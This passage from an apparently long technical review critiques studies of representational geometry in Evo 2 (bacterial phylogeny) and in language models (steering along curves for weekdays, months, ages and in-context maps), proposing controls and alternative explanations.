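The reference distances came from the Genome Taxonomy Database (GTDB), which includes a tree of bacteria based on 120 genes they share. Branch lengths reflect the number of mutations in those genes.

If the model were given versions of the same gene, close relatives would have nearly identical inputs, and even an untrained model would give them similar activations. *Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses* reports a result with this problem. In its language model for viruses, the cosine similarity between embeddings of related proteins tracked their genetic distance, with a correlation of 0.71 for sequences absent from training. Much of that correlation could come from the similarity of the inputs.

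Goodfire avoided this by sampling random regions of 4,000 bases from each genome until the samples covered about 5% of it. For a genome of four million bases, that is 50 regions. The researchers ran each region through Evo 2 and took the activations at layer 24 of 32. They kept only the activations for the last 2,000 bases of each region, so that the model always had at least 2,000 bases of context, and averaged these across all regions to get one vector per species.

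The researchers chose layer 24 because classifiers trained on its activations were best at predicting taxonomic groups. GTDB bases these groups on its tree, so this choice favours a match with the tree. Reporting the correlation for every layer would show how much the choice of layer matters.

With angular distance and k = 27, graph distance rose roughly linearly with branch length, except at the largest branch lengths. Almost all the species pairs at those lengths included a member of Mycoplasmatales, an order of bacteria with no cell walls, very small genomes and an unusual use of stop codons. Goodfire suggests that the graph may not capture this group well.

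Goodfire's text gives no correlations for these comparisons. The replicators report a Spearman correlation of 0.80 between cosine distance and branch length, and a Pearson correlation of 0.78 between graph distance and branch length. Because these are different statistics, we can't tell from them whether graph distance matches branch length better than cosine distance does. A Pearson correlation of 0.78 leaves about 39% of the variance in branch length unexplained, so the match is far from an isometry up to scale.

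The 2,400 species form about 2.9 million pairs, but these provide much weaker evidence than 2.9 million independent observations would. Many pairs have a species in common, and the species themselves share ancestors, so thousands of them may have inherited the same change in one ancestor's DNA. Arcadia Science (2025) describes the biologist Joseph Felsenstein's argument that related species are not independent observations, and notes that ignoring this can change a dataset's apparent statistical power by two orders of magnitude. A high correlation could depend on a few early splits in the tree.

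### Paths through living species

The path between two bacteria in the tree runs through their ancestors, but the data contain only living species, so a path through the k-NN graph can't include those ancestors.

The graph can make a perfect representation look distorted. Suppose species A1 and A2 are 0.4 apart in the tree, B1 and B2 are also 0.4 apart, every A is 2.0 from every B, and the model reproduces all these distances exactly. If the only edge between the two groups joins A2 to B2, the graph distance from A2 to B2 is correct, but the graph distance from A1 to B1 is 0.4 + 2.0 + 0.4 = 2.8, which is 40% too long.

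We could measure the size of this effect by building a graph with k = 27 from the branch lengths instead of the model's distances, then checking how well its shortest paths match the original branch lengths. If the correlation is well below 1, some of the scatter in Goodfire's result comes from the method.

Evidence from another biological model suggests that graph distance may add little. *What topological and geometric structure do biological foundation models learn?* tested whether genes that regulate one another are closer together in the model than other pairs. Using graph distance instead of straight-line distance raised the probability that a regulatory pair is closer than a non-regulatory one by only 0.013. The improvement was significant in 7 of 12 layers. However, this task differs from matching branch lengths.

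### A flat subspace that matches the tree

Goodfire also looked for a flat subspace in which distances match the tree without a graph. They trained a linear map that reduces each species' activation to ten numbers. The map is trained to make distances between the reduced vectors, after rescaling, predict branch length. A second term in the training objective favors maps that keep enough information to rebuild the original activations.

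The predicted distances had a correlation of 0.98 with branch length for the species used in training. The subspace contained about 70% of the variance in the species averages.

The 0.98 is weak evidence on its own. Each activation in the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2, which Goodfire probably used, has 4,096 numbers, more than there are species. A linear map can therefore send the species to almost any positions in ten dimensions, including positions that match a shuffled tree. The reconstruction term limits this freedom, but it is hard to say by how much.

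The results for held-out species are more informative. In each run, Goodfire held out about 20 clades (groups made up of an ancestor and its descendants), each containing about 1% of the species. The correlation for these clades was about 0.9. For other held-out species, it was about as high as for the training set, presumably because their close relatives were in that set. Goodfire suggests that each clade may have its own direction, which the map can't learn to ignore unless it is trained on that clade.

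A clade of about 24 species often has close relatives among the remaining 80%, so the result of 0.9 mainly shows that the map works for new branches near those used to fit it. Holding out a whole phylum, one of the broadest groups of bacteria, would be a harder test.

The linear map was fitted to branch lengths, and its success shows that a linear projection can recover them. Because the graph was built from activations alone, its result shows that relatedness influences which activations are neighbours even when nobody has selected the relevant directions. A higher correlation for the map therefore doesn't make the graph's result redundant.

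But the map weakens the case for measuring along a curve. Goodfire says the representation is a flat structure with ripples on top, and that distances within the flat part match the expected ones directly. To test whether the ripples matter, one could build a graph inside the ten-dimensional subspace and compare its distances for held-out clades with angular distances in the same subspace. Repeating this with the first ten principal components would show how well a flat space found without supervision matches the tree.

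### Structural probes

Earlier research on grammar used a similar map. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (2019), John Hewitt and Christopher Manning learned a linear map under which the squared distance between two words approximates the number of steps between them in the sentence's syntax tree.

Squaring the distance has a geometric justification. Suppose we give every branch of a tree its own direction, at right angles to all the others, and a length equal to the square root of its length in the tree. We place each species at the sum of the branches leading to it from the root. When we subtract one species' position from another's, the branches they share cancel. By Pythagoras, the squared distance between the two species is then the total length, in the tree, of the branches that connect them.

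In this arrangement, straight-line distance ranks all pairs of species in the same order as branch length, and its square is exactly proportional to branch length. If all species are equally far from the root, cosine similarity falls in proportion to branch length. Theorem 1 requires cosine similarity to fall in proportion to the square of the distance between nearby values, so a model could represent a tree perfectly in a form the theorem doesn't cover. Goodfire compared branch length with angular distance. Fitting squared distance as well would show which form describes Evo 2 better.

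### A much weaker replication

*(Re)Finding A Phylogenetic Manifold In Evo2* (2026) describes an attempt by Jake Yukich and a teammate to reproduce these results in October 2025, as part of an AI safety training programme called ARENA. They had 4.5 days and one graphics processor. They used 2,458 species of bacteria, about 2.3% of those in the GTDB tree, with the same layer, region length, angular distance and k as Goodfire.

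| Distance compared with branch length | Statistic | Goodfire | Replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine distance | Spearman | 0.80 | 0.105 |
| Graph distance | Pearson | 0.78 | 0.379 |
| Learned subspace, training species | Pearson | 0.98 | 0.504 |
| Learned subspace, held-out clades | Correlation | About 0.9 | Not measured |

The replicators concluded that they had reproduced the qualitative finding. Some major classes of bacteria formed separate clusters in their plot of the learned subspace. Separate clusters are a much weaker result than a match with branch length, because a model could separate the classes without reproducing the distances between them.

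The rise from 0.105 to 0.379 also doesn't show that the graph improved the match, because it compares a Spearman correlation with a Pearson one. For the learned subspace, the replicators report a Spearman correlation of 0.395 and a Pearson correlation of 0.504, so the two measures can differ on the same data.

They also say that their 0.504 is not directly comparable with 0.98, because they believe the 0.98 came from held-out clades. But Goodfire's page gives 0.98 for the training species and about 0.9 for the held-out clades. Both 0.98 and 0.504 come from training species, so the large gap between them needs another explanation.

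### Why were the correlations lower?

The replicators suggest that k = 27 may have produced a poor graph for their data. They copied this value from Goodfire, who had chosen it as the smallest k that connected a different set of species. In the replication, it could be too small to connect the graph or large enough to add short circuits. But cosine distance doesn't use a graph, and its correlation with branch length also dropped, from 0.80 to 0.105. The main cause must therefore lie in the species, the activations or the reference distances.

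Species selection is a plausible cause. The replicators took their species from three files of Evo 2's training data, whereas Goodfire doesn't say how it chose its species. Correlations depend on the range of distances in the sample, and in the replication, branch lengths between pairs of species clustered around 2 to 2.5. If Evo 2 separates close relatives well but places all distant species about equally far apart, a sample with few close relatives will have a low correlation. Mathewson's correlations for languages also fell when distant pairs were included. Reporting correlations separately for close and distant species would show whether this happened here.

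The activations may also have been noisier, because the replicators may have sampled less of each genome than the roughly 5% they report. They also mention "5 samples per genome", and five regions of 4,000 bases cover only 0.5% of a genome of four million bases. Their running times don't show which figure is right, because those are inconsistent too. Six hours for all 2,458 species is about 9 seconds per genome, but elsewhere they give about 30 seconds.

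We can roughly estimate how much using only five regions would lower the correlation by assuming that noise from sampling regions is the only reason Goodfire's cosine correlation is 0.80 rather than 1. With a tenth as many regions, the errors in squared distances would have 10 to 100 times the variance, depending on how large the noise is compared with the differences between species. The correlation would then fall to between 0.39 and 0.13. Too few regions could therefore explain most of the drop, but only under assumptions that favour this explanation.

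The weak result for the learned subspace probably has another cause. The replicators also had more numbers per activation than species, and they report that the reconstruction term had almost no effect, so their map could put the species almost anywhere. If ten dimensions can fit the tree as well as Goodfire's result suggests, the training correlation should have been much higher than 0.504, even with uninformative activations. The replicators say training converged well, but the map may have needed far more than 100 passes through the data.

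Programming errors are also possible. The replicators found and fixed a bug that had silently loaded outdated activations in some early runs. Their plots showed impossible values of Chatterjee's ξ, which they attribute to an overflow error. They offer to share their saved activations, so others could check the graph and retrain the map without running Evo 2 again, but testing the effect of more regions would require new activations.

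### Could short sequences explain the match?

Sampling regions at random prevents the model from comparing versions of the same gene, but it doesn't remove genome-wide properties. These include GC content (the share of bases that are G or C), the preferred codons and the frequencies of short sequences such as GATC. These properties tend to be similar in related bacteria, and averaging over many regions makes them easier to detect.

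Biologists can group bacteria using these frequencies alone. *Resolving Prokaryotic Taxonomy without rRNA* compared genomes by their frequencies of sequences two to nine bases long. For most genomes, the nearest neighbour belonged to the same phylum, and often to the same genus or species. *Phylogenetic trees of closely related bacterial species and subspecies* used a similar method for bacteria that are hard to tell apart by 16S rRNA, the gene biologists usually compare.

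Goodfire's own results suggest that such frequencies matter. The main axis of the learned subspace correlated with the frequencies of certain codons. The researchers also trained a model to predict positions in the subspace from just the genome-wide frequencies of the 340 possible sequences up to four bases long. Its predictions had a correlation of about 0.9 with the real positions.

This doesn't prove that Evo 2 represents only these frequencies. Related species have similar frequencies and similar activations, so each could predict the other even if Evo 2 relied on something else. Neither study reports repeating the whole analysis, including the graph and the held-out clades, with each species' 340 frequencies in place of its activations. If the frequencies matched the tree just as well, the correlations would not be evidence that Evo 2 has learned more about evolution than the frequencies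 show.

*What DNA Foundation Models Learn Beyond Sequence Composition* (Civale, Bagdanov and Magi, 2026) compared DNA models with counts of six-base sequences on 57 other tasks, such as recognising the regions that switch genes on. The counts beat Evo 2's activations on 52 tasks, and adding the activations to the counts helped on only 8. These results come from the last layer of a smaller version of Evo 2, and the tasks concerned what a stretch of DNA does, so a middle layer of the larger version could still represent species better than the counts do.

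Civale and colleagues also describe a way to separate the two explanations. They shuffle a sequence while preserving the exact count of every six-base string in it. They don't report results of this test for Evo 2, but one could shuffle each sampled region this way, run it through the model again, and recompute the distances between species. If the distances still match the tree, the counts are enough to produce the match. If the match is much weaker, Evo 2 must also use longer patterns or the order in which short ones appear.

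Another option is to choose species for which the explanations predict different distances, such as distant relatives with similar GC content and codon preferences, or close relatives that differ in both. If Evo 2 places distantly related species together when they are similar in these ways, its distances don't follow the tree.

Evo 2 may also have learned about the tree more directly, from labels in its training data. According to the replicators, the data for a later stage of training include labels that give each sequence's taxonomic groups about every 131,000 bases. The replicators left these labels out of their own inputs, but the model may already have learned from them during training. Activations from a version of the model saved before this stage would show whether the labels matter.

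### Comparing trees instead of distances

Critics of Goodfire's study propose building a tree from Evo 2's activations and comparing it with the biological one. A correlation between distances can be high even if many branches are in the wrong place.

An example with four species shows why. Suppose A and B are 2.0 apart, C and D are 2.0 apart, and every other pair is 2.1 apart. The species can be divided into two pairs in three ways, and the correct division has the smallest sum of distances within pairs. AB and CD add up to 4.0, while the other two divisions each add up to 4.2. If the model's distance between A and B is slightly more than 10% too long, the correct division no longer has the smallest sum. An error of this size would hardly affect a correlation over millions of pairs.

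Neighbour joining is a standard way to turn a table of distances into a tree. It starts with all species attached to a central point and repeatedly joins whichever two species or groups give the shortest total tree. *PhyloGen* (2024) applies it to embeddings from the DNA model DNABERT2 to get a first tree, then refines that tree.

*Learning Deep Phylogeny Through Epistasis-Aware Geometry* (2026) uses two measures to score trees built from a model's distances. Each internal branch of a tree divides the species into two groups, and the normalised Robinson-Foulds distance is the share of these divisions that appear in only one of the two trees being compared. A division with a single misplaced species counts as a complete mismatch. Quartet distance is less strict, because it is the share of four-species sets that the two trees pair differently. A random tree pairs about one third of the quartets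 correctly.

There are about 1.4 trillion ways to choose four of the 2,400 species, but a random sample would be enough. The same test should also be run on a tree built from short-sequence frequencies, because a tree from Evo 2 could easily beat chance and still be no better than the frequency-based tree.

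## Does the model use the geometry?

If the distances between a model's activations closely match the calendar, the activations contain the calendar's structure, but the model may not use it. GPT-2's ring of weekdays, for example, doesn't enable it to answer weekday questions. To test whether a model uses a shape, researchers move an activation along it and record how the output changes. Wurgaft and colleagues ran the broadest set of these tests, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B.

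### One curve for activations and one for outputs

The researchers asked the model simple addition questions whose answers were weekdays, months, letters or ages, such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They took the activation at the last token in layer 28 of 32, kept 64 principal components, and averaged over questions with the same correct answer. They then fitted a spline through these averages and measured lengths along it.

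They fitted a second curve to the model's outputs. For weekday questions, an output is a list of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for all other tokens combined. The Hellinger distance between two such lists p and q is

d_H(p, q) = √(½ Σ (√p_i − √q_i)²) = √(1 − Σ √(p_i q_i)).

The Hellinger distance between two lists of probabilities is 0 if the lists are identical and 1 if no outcome has a positive probability in both. Suppose the model always puts 90% on the correct day and 5% on each neighbouring day. Monday's output is then 0.76 from Tuesday's, 0.97 from Wednesday's and 1 from Thursday's. Because the direct distance is almost the same for days two apart as for days three apart, Wurgaft and colleagues instead added up short Hellinger steps along the output curve.

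The table shows how well two distances between activations correlate with path length along the output curve.

| Answers | Path along the activation curve | Straight line between activations |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that the two curves are approximately isometric up to scale, and that straight-line distance does not show this. But the second column compares straight-line distance between activations with path length between outputs. Suppose activations and outputs matched perfectly, both lying on the bent loop of months from the graph example. Their path lengths would have a correlation of 1.00, but straight-line distance between activations would have a correlation of only 0.70 with path length between outputs. A fairer baseline would use straight-line distance for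 both.

### How much of the correlation is built in?

For letters and ages, Wurgaft and colleagues joined the averages in their true order, so the curve runs from age 10 to 11 to 12 wherever those averages lie. For weekdays and months, they ordered the averages by their angle in the plane of the first two principal components, which doesn't rely on the calendar, though they decided in advance that these curves should close into loops.

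When two open curves join the same values in the same order, the path length between two values grows with the number of steps between them on both curves. Suppose the 90 steps between consecutive ages vary in length on each curve, with a standard deviation of 20% of the mean, and the step lengths on one curve are unrelated to those on the other. The expected correlation between path lengths is still about 0.999, the reported value. With a standard deviation of 50%, it is about 0.99. Even if the steps were equal on one curve and grew steadily from 1 unit to 179 on the other, the correlation would be about 0.91.

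The isometry may still be real, since two evenly spaced curves are isometric up to scale. But we can conclude little from a correlation of 0.999 for ages except that neither curve is spaced very unevenly. A k-NN graph would be a stronger test because it is built without using the order of the points.

For every task except ages and one of the in-context tasks below, Wurgaft and colleagues added points along the path between each pair of averages. They left out pairs of points from the same path, because the distance between them is part of a longer distance and would inflate the correlation. This doesn't remove the effect of a shared order, because paths on one curve overlap. For example, the path from C to Q contains the path from D to P, so distances from different paths still grow together.

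A shuffled-order control would measure the effect directly. The researcher would shuffle the ages, fit both splines in that order, recompute the correlation, and repeat this many times. With 91 ages, the shuffled correlations would probably also be about 0.99, because distance along each path still grows with every step. If so, correlating the lengths of the 90 individual steps would be more informative, because those don't grow with rank.

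When Gupta and colleagues fitted splines to weekdays, they also confirmed that the shortest closed tour through the seven averages follows the calendar. Seven points have 360 possible closed tours, so this would rarely happen by chance. The check supports the order of the days, but not the spacing between them.

### Steering along the curve

Steering means overwriting an activation while the model processes a prompt in order to change its output. Wurgaft and colleagues moved activations from one average to another, such as from Monday's to Thursday's, in 50 steps along both the curve and a straight line. They averaged the outputs over 16 prompts.

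Along the curve, probability shifted from Monday to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Along the straight line, it jumped between non-adjacent days, which the researchers call teleportation. Near the middle of some straight lines, the model gave unrelated tokens more probability than any single value of the concept.

They measured how far each output was from the nearest point on the output curve using the Bhattacharyya distance, −log Σ √(p_i q_i), which is 0 for identical distributions and has no upper limit. They call the sum of these distances over the 50 steps the energy of the path, and treat low energy as a sign that the outputs resemble those the model gives without intervention. For weekdays, the energy was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the straight line. Across the four tasks, the curve's energy was lower by a factor of 2.8 on average.

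The absolute difference for weekdays is small. Spread over 50 steps, the energies of 0.34 and 0.93 correspond to typical overlaps Σ √(p_i q_i) of about 0.99 and 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match. For ages, the energies of 5.21 and 13.49 correspond to typical overlaps of about 0.90 and 0.76.

The two kinds of steering also differ in how much of the activation they change. Steering along the curve changed the prompt's activation only in the 64 principal components, whereas steering along the straight line replaced the whole activation. Some of the unnatural outputs could therefore come from losing information about the prompt rather than from leaving the curve.

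Oozeer and colleagues repeated the comparison with both paths confined to the same 64 components, using the instruction-tuned version of the model and several phrasings of each question. The curve's advantage almost disappeared.

| Answers | Original: straight line | Original: curve | Repeat: straight line | Repeat: curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.101 | 0.101 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 0.112 | 0.115 |
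| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 0.026 | 0.023 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 0.188 | 0.208 |

The energies in the two studies are probably on different scales, so they should be compared only within a study. The repeat doesn't refute the original result, because its steering often failed, and two paths that hardly affect the output will have similar energies whatever their shapes. For weekdays, the most likely token was a weekday at only about 4% to 5% of the steps, and the final activation produced the intended day in only 29% of cases.

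A cleaner experiment would use the same kind of replacement for both paths in a setting where steering works. Gupta and colleagues take a prompt's activation, subtract the average activation for its day, and add a point on the curve. This method would suit the experiment because it keeps whatever else the prompt contributed and would work equally well for points on a straight line.

### Waypoints or curvature?

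A curve from Monday to Thursday passes exactly through the averages for Tuesday and Wednesday. If inserting the average for Tuesday makes the model answer "Tuesday", the output will pass through Tuesday whatever the curve does between averages. Oozeer and colleagues make the same point about their replication, where they say the curve passed through 95% of the expected intermediate ages by construction.

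The orderly outputs could therefore come from the averages used as waypoints. One test is to join the averages with straight segments instead of a smooth curve. If the outputs are just as orderly, the curvature between neighbouring values doesn't matter. Another is to join the averages in a shuffled order, such as Monday, Friday, Tuesday. The outputs would probably follow the shuffled order at the averages, but if the calendar order matters, they should change less smoothly in between.

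*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) suggests a different explanation for the jumps. It reports that natural activations lie in separate basins, and that later layers pull a disturbed activation back towards one of them. On this account, steering works by moving an activation into another basin, and a straight line produces a jump when it crosses into the basin of a distant value. Movement along the curve should also have little effect on the output inside a basin and a sudden effect at its edge, so equal distances along the curve would not change the output equally.

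### From outputs back to activations

The reverse test avoids some of these problems because it doesn't supply the activation curve. Wurgaft and colleagues chose a path along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce it. The search started with a straight line between two averages and adjusted that line until the outputs matched the targets as closely as possible. If the activation curve were irrelevant, we wouldn't expect the search to end up near it.

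The resulting paths moved towards the curve. The researchers scored them with a version of R² that equals 1 when every point of a path lies on the curve.

| Answers | Optimised path | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.47 | 0.24 |

This is the best evidence in the study that the shape and the outputs are connected, but an optimised path could still differ greatly from the activation curve. The score counts only the directions in which the activation curve extends, so the path could move in other directions without lowering its score. Many different activations can produce nearly the same weekday probabilities, because those probabilities have only a few degrees of freedom while the search could vary 32 components. The search was again given the waypoints, because the target outputs included the intermediate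 values.

The study also includes a small network trained to predict video frames of a car in a valley. Path lengths in its activations correlated at 0.99 with path lengths in its output, while straight-line distances correlated at only 0.06. But the researchers computed this "output", a set of position probabilities, from the distances between an activation and the average activation for each position. Both sets of lengths therefore come from the same activations, so their close match is not independent evidence that the network uses the geometry.

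### Maps learned from a prompt

With weekdays and ages, the model may have learned both the geometry and the answers from the same patterns in text. *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by inventing the structure. It assigned unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", to the points of a grid or ring. For the grid, the prompt listed the words visited on a random walk. With a long enough prompt, the activations for the words took on the layout of the grid or ring, which can't have come from training.

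Wurgaft and colleagues fitted surfaces instead of curves for a 5 × 5 grid and a 9 × 9 cylinder, using walks of 2,048 words. Path lengths on the activation surface had a correlation of 0.99 with those on the output surface for both graphs. For straight-line distances between activations, the correlation was 0.90 for the grid and 0.81 for the cylinder. Moving an activation along one axis of the grid changed the predicted position along that axis and barely changed it along the other. Moving along straight lines between activations again made the predicted position jump.

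These correlations compare the two fitted surfaces with each other, not with the known reference distance. The researchers also gave the fitting procedure each word's true grid coordinates. Their paths follow straight lines in those coordinates, so opposite corners of the 5 × 5 grid are about 5.7 units apart, although a walk along the grid takes eight steps. To test the geometry without supplying the coordinates, one could build a k-NN graph from the activations alone and compare its path lengths with the number of grid steps.

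The activation surface for the grid is also bent into part of a sphere. Wurgaft and colleagues attribute this to the random walk, which visits the middle of the grid more often than its edges. A researcher could vary how often each point is visited while keeping the graph the same, to measure how much frequency distorts distance. With years or dates, this experiment would require retraining the model.

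The model might not need the map to predict the next word. It can also look back to an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict whatever followed it, a mechanism called an induction circuit. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) mixed walks from two competing graphs in one prompt. At intermediate mixtures, the activations contained both layouts at once, in orthogonal subspaces. Copying late-layer activations from one prompt to another transferred almost all of the preference for one graph. Adding the difference between the two graphs' activations also shifted predictions in the intended direction, while controls with matched lengths or shuffled labels did not. The researchers conclude that the model probably infers the graph and runs induction circuits in parallel.

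Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, reproduced the layouts and then asked models to apply them. The model had to predict a valid neighbour either immediately after the walk or after several intervening tokens of instructions. The models struggled to use the layouts they had represented. A map can therefore be clear in the activations and respond to steering without the model being able to use it for a slightly different task.

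### Should distance depend on the output?

All the distances between activations so far treat every direction in activation space equally. An opposing view holds that two activations are far apart only if they lead to different outputs. Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, gives an explicit formula for activations at the last layer. Let W be the matrix that turns an activation h into one score per token, with a row w_t for each token t, and let p be the resulting probabilities. The Fisher metric is

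G(h) = Wᵀ (diag(p) − ppᵀ) W,

and a tiny step v has the squared length vᵀG(h)v. To see what this measures, note that the step changes the score of token t by w_t · v. The squared length is the variance of these changes across tokens, with each token weighted by its probability. If a step raises all scores equally, the probabilities stay the same and the step has length zero.

Fisher length also depends on how certain the model is. Suppose only two answers are possible and a step changes the difference between their scores by a small amount δ. The step's squared length is p(1 − p)δ², where p is the probability of the first answer. The same step is therefore about five times as long when the answers are equally likely as when one has 99% probability. Most of the distance from Monday to Tuesday lies near the point where the model switches between them.

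For small steps, the squared Hellinger distance is one eighth of the squared Fisher length. Path lengths along the output curve in the study by Wurgaft and colleagues are therefore Fisher lengths divided by √8.

The argument for this metric is that activations affect behaviour only through their effects on outputs. Oozeer and colleagues therefore regard the version for earlier layers as the right target for steering. This version, called a pullback metric, measures a small change at layer 28 by its effect on the output after passing through the remaining layers.

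A pullback metric should not replace ordinary distance when the question is what a model represents, for two good reasons. First, the output distribution covers only the next token. After "The treaty of 1944", the next word may be "was" whatever the year, so the metric would put 1914 and 1944 almost no distance apart, although the model may need the year later in the sentence. Second, the metric makes distances between activations equal to distances between outputs by definition, so checking whether the two match would no longer be a test.

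*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) develops the output-based view of distance for the final step, where the model turns scores into probabilities. It leaves intermediate layers to future work. Most of the measurements of years and dates come from earlier layers or from embeddings, where it is less clear which outputs should define the distance.

### The shortest path may skip the values in between

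Oozeer and colleagues applied the output-based view by training a small network to map activations into a new space where straight-line distances reproduce the Hellinger distances between outputs. They then steered along the shortest path under this learned metric. The method needs a list of possible answers, such as the seven weekdays, but not their order or the correct answer to each question.

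On weekdays, they also computed the exact pullback metric, which is feasible because only about three layers come after layer 28. The learned and exact paths differed by an average of 0.2% of the distance between their endpoints, and both had an energy of 0.0085, about a twelfth that of the curve or the straight line. The learned metric also did better than the curve and the straight line on months, with an energy of 0.046, but worse on letters (0.035) and much worse on ages (0.531).

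These comparisons have the earlier confound in reverse, because the learned paths replaced the whole activation while the others replaced only 64 components. Oozeer and colleagues acknowledge this, and also found that none of the 22 versions they ran on 64 components steered the model at all.

Their paths passed through 63% of the intermediate weekdays but only 14% of the intermediate ages. An output-based path might skip values because skipping them makes the path shorter. In the weekday example above, where each output puts 90% on one day and 5% on each neighbour, going from Monday to Thursday through the outputs for Tuesday and Wednesday has a Hellinger length of at least 2.40. Fading out the probabilities for Monday while fading in those for Thursday has a length of only 1.11, so the shortest path through all possible outputs skips the outputs for Tuesday and Wednesday.

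The calendar's order appears only if the path has to stay close to outputs the model gives without intervention. So the output-based metric alone can't explain why a concept has its geometry. The researcher must also specify which outputs count as natural, and fitting a curve through the averages does this by fixing their order.

### Beliefs about a number

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, studied a concept whose values form a continuum. They gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the distribution, so the researchers could use them to determine what mean and spread the model had inferred.

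When the mean varied from 300 to 700 and the standard deviation stayed at 100, the activations formed a curve. Steering last-layer activations in a straight line towards the average for 700 moved the mean from 300 to 500 as intended, but the predicted numbers became much more spread out. Steering along the curve kept the spread close to 100. This is better evidence for the curve than a smooth sequence of weekdays, because the straight line also changed a second measurable quantity, the spread.

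But a path can leave the curve and still pass through states that the model reaches by itself. When the numbers in the prompt switched abruptly from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the model's predicted mean adjusted quickly, but its spread grew and took about 300 tokens to return to normal. So the model's own activations left the curve of constant spread when the evidence changed.

This setting could also separate the two views of distance. For normal distributions with the same standard deviation, the Fisher distance is the difference between their means divided by that standard deviation. Means of 300 and 700 are therefore 4 apart when the standard deviation is 100, and 8 apart when it is 50. The curve should be about twice as long in the second case if activation geometry follows the outputs, but the same length in both if it follows the numerical values of the means.

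### What steering on small, ordered tasks leaves open

In the tasks with weekdays, months, letters and ages, the answer is itself a value of the concept, and the interventions take place a few layers before the model outputs it. The average activation for Thursday is taken over questions that the model is about to answer with "Thursday", so it isn't surprising that inserting this average produces that answer. Feucht and colleagues found that the same model adds months using ordinary base-ten arithmetic, so the loop of months near the output may hold the result of a calculation that did not use a loop.

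The steering interventions show how later layers respond to an activation at each point on the path. Even an orderly response doesn't mean that the model moves along the path itself. When it answers a question about Thursday, its activation doesn't first pass through Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday. To show that a model computes with the geometry, researchers would have to change an intermediate value that it uses to work out a different answer. For example, they could move a person's birth date along its curve and check whether the model's answer about who is older changes when that date passes the other person's. Wurgaft and colleagues list such intermediate values as future work, along with concepts like refusal and flattery, which have no predefined order and affect whole passages instead of one token.

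None of these experiments tests whether the model uses the distance between years or only their order. If GPT-2 spaces recent years farther apart, that spacing might help a later layer distinguish 1998 from 1999 more reliably than 1908 from 1909. If the later layer uses only the order, the spacing would have no effect. An experiment could begin to test this by moving activations the same distance in the early and recent parts of the curve and comparing how much the model's answers about dates change.
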